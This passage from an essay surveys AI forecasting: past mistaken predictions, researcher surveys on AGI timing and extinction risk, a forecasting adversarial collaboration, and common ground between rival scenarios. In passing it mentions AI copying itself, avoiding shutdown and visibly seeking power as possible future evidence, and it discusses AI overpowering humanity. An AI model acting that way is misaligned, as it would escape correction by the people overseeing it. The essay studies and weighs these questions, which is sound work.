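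These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in a forecasting record, but it is nearly right for someone deciding whether to prepare. Todd also tested forecasters while progress was speeding up, which favored those most optimistic about its pace.

In August 2025, Todd was more bullish than most of a forecasting panel but still expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, which is what we would expect if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about slow adoption.

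Earlier generations of AI researchers made far worse mistakes in the optimistic direction. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) gives these examples:

- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39.
- In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
- In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.
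- In 1988 Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

These were leaders of the field, so expertise and confidence together don't make a date reliable. But the archive lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. It also includes I. J. Good's statement that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by 2000. The lack of anything close to such a machine by then counts against his statement but doesn't refute it, because he claimed only that the machine was more likely than not.

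Like these pioneers, some of today's forecasters treat success at intellectually hard tasks as a sign that general ability is near. Today's evidence is broader, because one model can write software, prove theorems and design proteins, whereas the early programs each did one thing.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues), the largest published survey, asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A survey of 738 researchers a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used a less demanding standard: machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median expert put the 50% date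 for those machines between 2040 and 2050.

A change of wording can move these dates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked other participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to take over every occupation. The participants may have thought of different things when asked about tasks and occupations, or may not have had settled views.

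Each survey participant gives only a few years, each paired with a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning these answers into one curve takes several judgement calls, such as which type of distribution to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the results from thousands of people.

A newer survey shows how far off such medians can be. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. It happened in 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. That date is also later than 2047, the date researchers gave in 2023 for AI outperforming humans at everything, including mathematics.

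Answers about extinction depend on wording too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the 2023 questions, which asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about people's inability to control AI causing such an outcome, the median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

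Survey results also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, a self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before hearing the speakers. AI researchers may be unusual in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Researchers are better placed to judge how AI will improve than whether it could defeat humanity, but even their forecasts of AI progress have been poor.

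The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's median expert expects AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The panel's results can also be misread. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It later corrected this, according to a commenter under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, because the question had asked what share of the panel would *say* in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23%, if they expect that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

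The newest survey, from November 2026, asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that many of them take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is, since a person can favour a slowdown because of a 2% risk or a 60% one.

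### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

When people explain why they changed their minds, their accounts can be more informative than a median forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mostly because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

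Success in mathematics is much better evidence that AI will do well at AI research than that it will do well at medicine, diplomacy or management. In AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can check many of the results, such as whether a change made training more efficient. Medicine, diplomacy and management mostly lack such checks.

Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called doom stories unfalsifiable, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil therefore accepts that very capable AI is likely within 14 years and could arrive in about two, though people often treat Erdil as a sceptic.

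### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics to try to find out which future observations would bring well-informed people on each side closer to agreement. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

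Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned group 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4.

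Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

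An example from the institute shows why even a good question does so little to narrow the disagreement. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Each has a different question, with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the concerned participant's estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4% after a yes and fall to 0.4% after a no. If the questions are independent, there is only a 4% chance of two yeses, which would bring the estimates within three points of each other. The most likely result, at 64%, is two noes, which would leave the estimates further apart than they started.

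The two groups also cared about different questions. Lethal new technologies or AI visibly seeking power would be the main things to change sceptics' minds, while the concerned group would respond mainly to progress in alignment. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities would have little effect on either group's views. AI winning a gold medal in mathematics, which the forecasters of 2022 got badly wrong, should therefore have changed few of these participants' minds about extinction.

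The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Most sceptics accepted that AI would become very capable but doubted that this would soon be enough to overpower humanity.

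The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group assumed that more intelligent species often drive others extinct. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group gave 40%, with harm defined more broadly to include a large fall in population or wellbeing.

The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Most people's views lie between the two groups, and one good question might change their views more than it would change the participants'.

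### The joint statement

A second attempt compared the two best-known opposing accounts, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology". At a workshop in July 2025, writers from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement.

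On capability, both sides thought that AI might beat human experts on almost every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. Both expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They didn't think it would, because they expect building it to require slow feedback from the real world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

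Both sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should have to be open about their safety measures. So a person can doubt the capability claim and still support much of the government policy its believers want.

Some of this agreement has since ended. The statement included a prediction that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI's mathematical results already make that doubtful. The "AI 2027" team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027. If Kapoor and Narayanan haven't changed their minds too, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement they looked for in 2025. By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether AI companies still need their human researchers.

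### From capability to extinction

On balance, people who expected AI to improve quickly have made more accurate forecasts, at least since 2022. Sceptics who still predict slow progress should explain why their forecasts will be more accurate this time. How much this record should raise someone's low estimate of extinction risk depends on their reasons for that estimate.

Two people might both think that AI able to overpower humanity would have a 10% chance of destroying it. If one gives such AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050 and the other gives it 5%, their estimates of the risk are 5% and 0.5%. If both raise the chance of such AI to 60% because of the forecasting record, the first person's estimate of the risk rises only from 5% to 6%, while the second's rises twelvefold, from 0.5% to 6%. Unlike these two people, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable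 AI, and the olympiad result has no bearing on whether killing everyone would be difficult.

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The record of "AI 2027" so far does not test that estimate. The scenario has been most accurate on revenue, coding and model capabilities. Its authors say they wrongly predicted how China's government would behave, and that their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was also less accurate on politics than on technology. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends heavily on how governments and the public respond, and on AI's goals, so accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether one will happen.

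The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. After the 2030 results, the institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years, not just two or three, hold different views about extinction.
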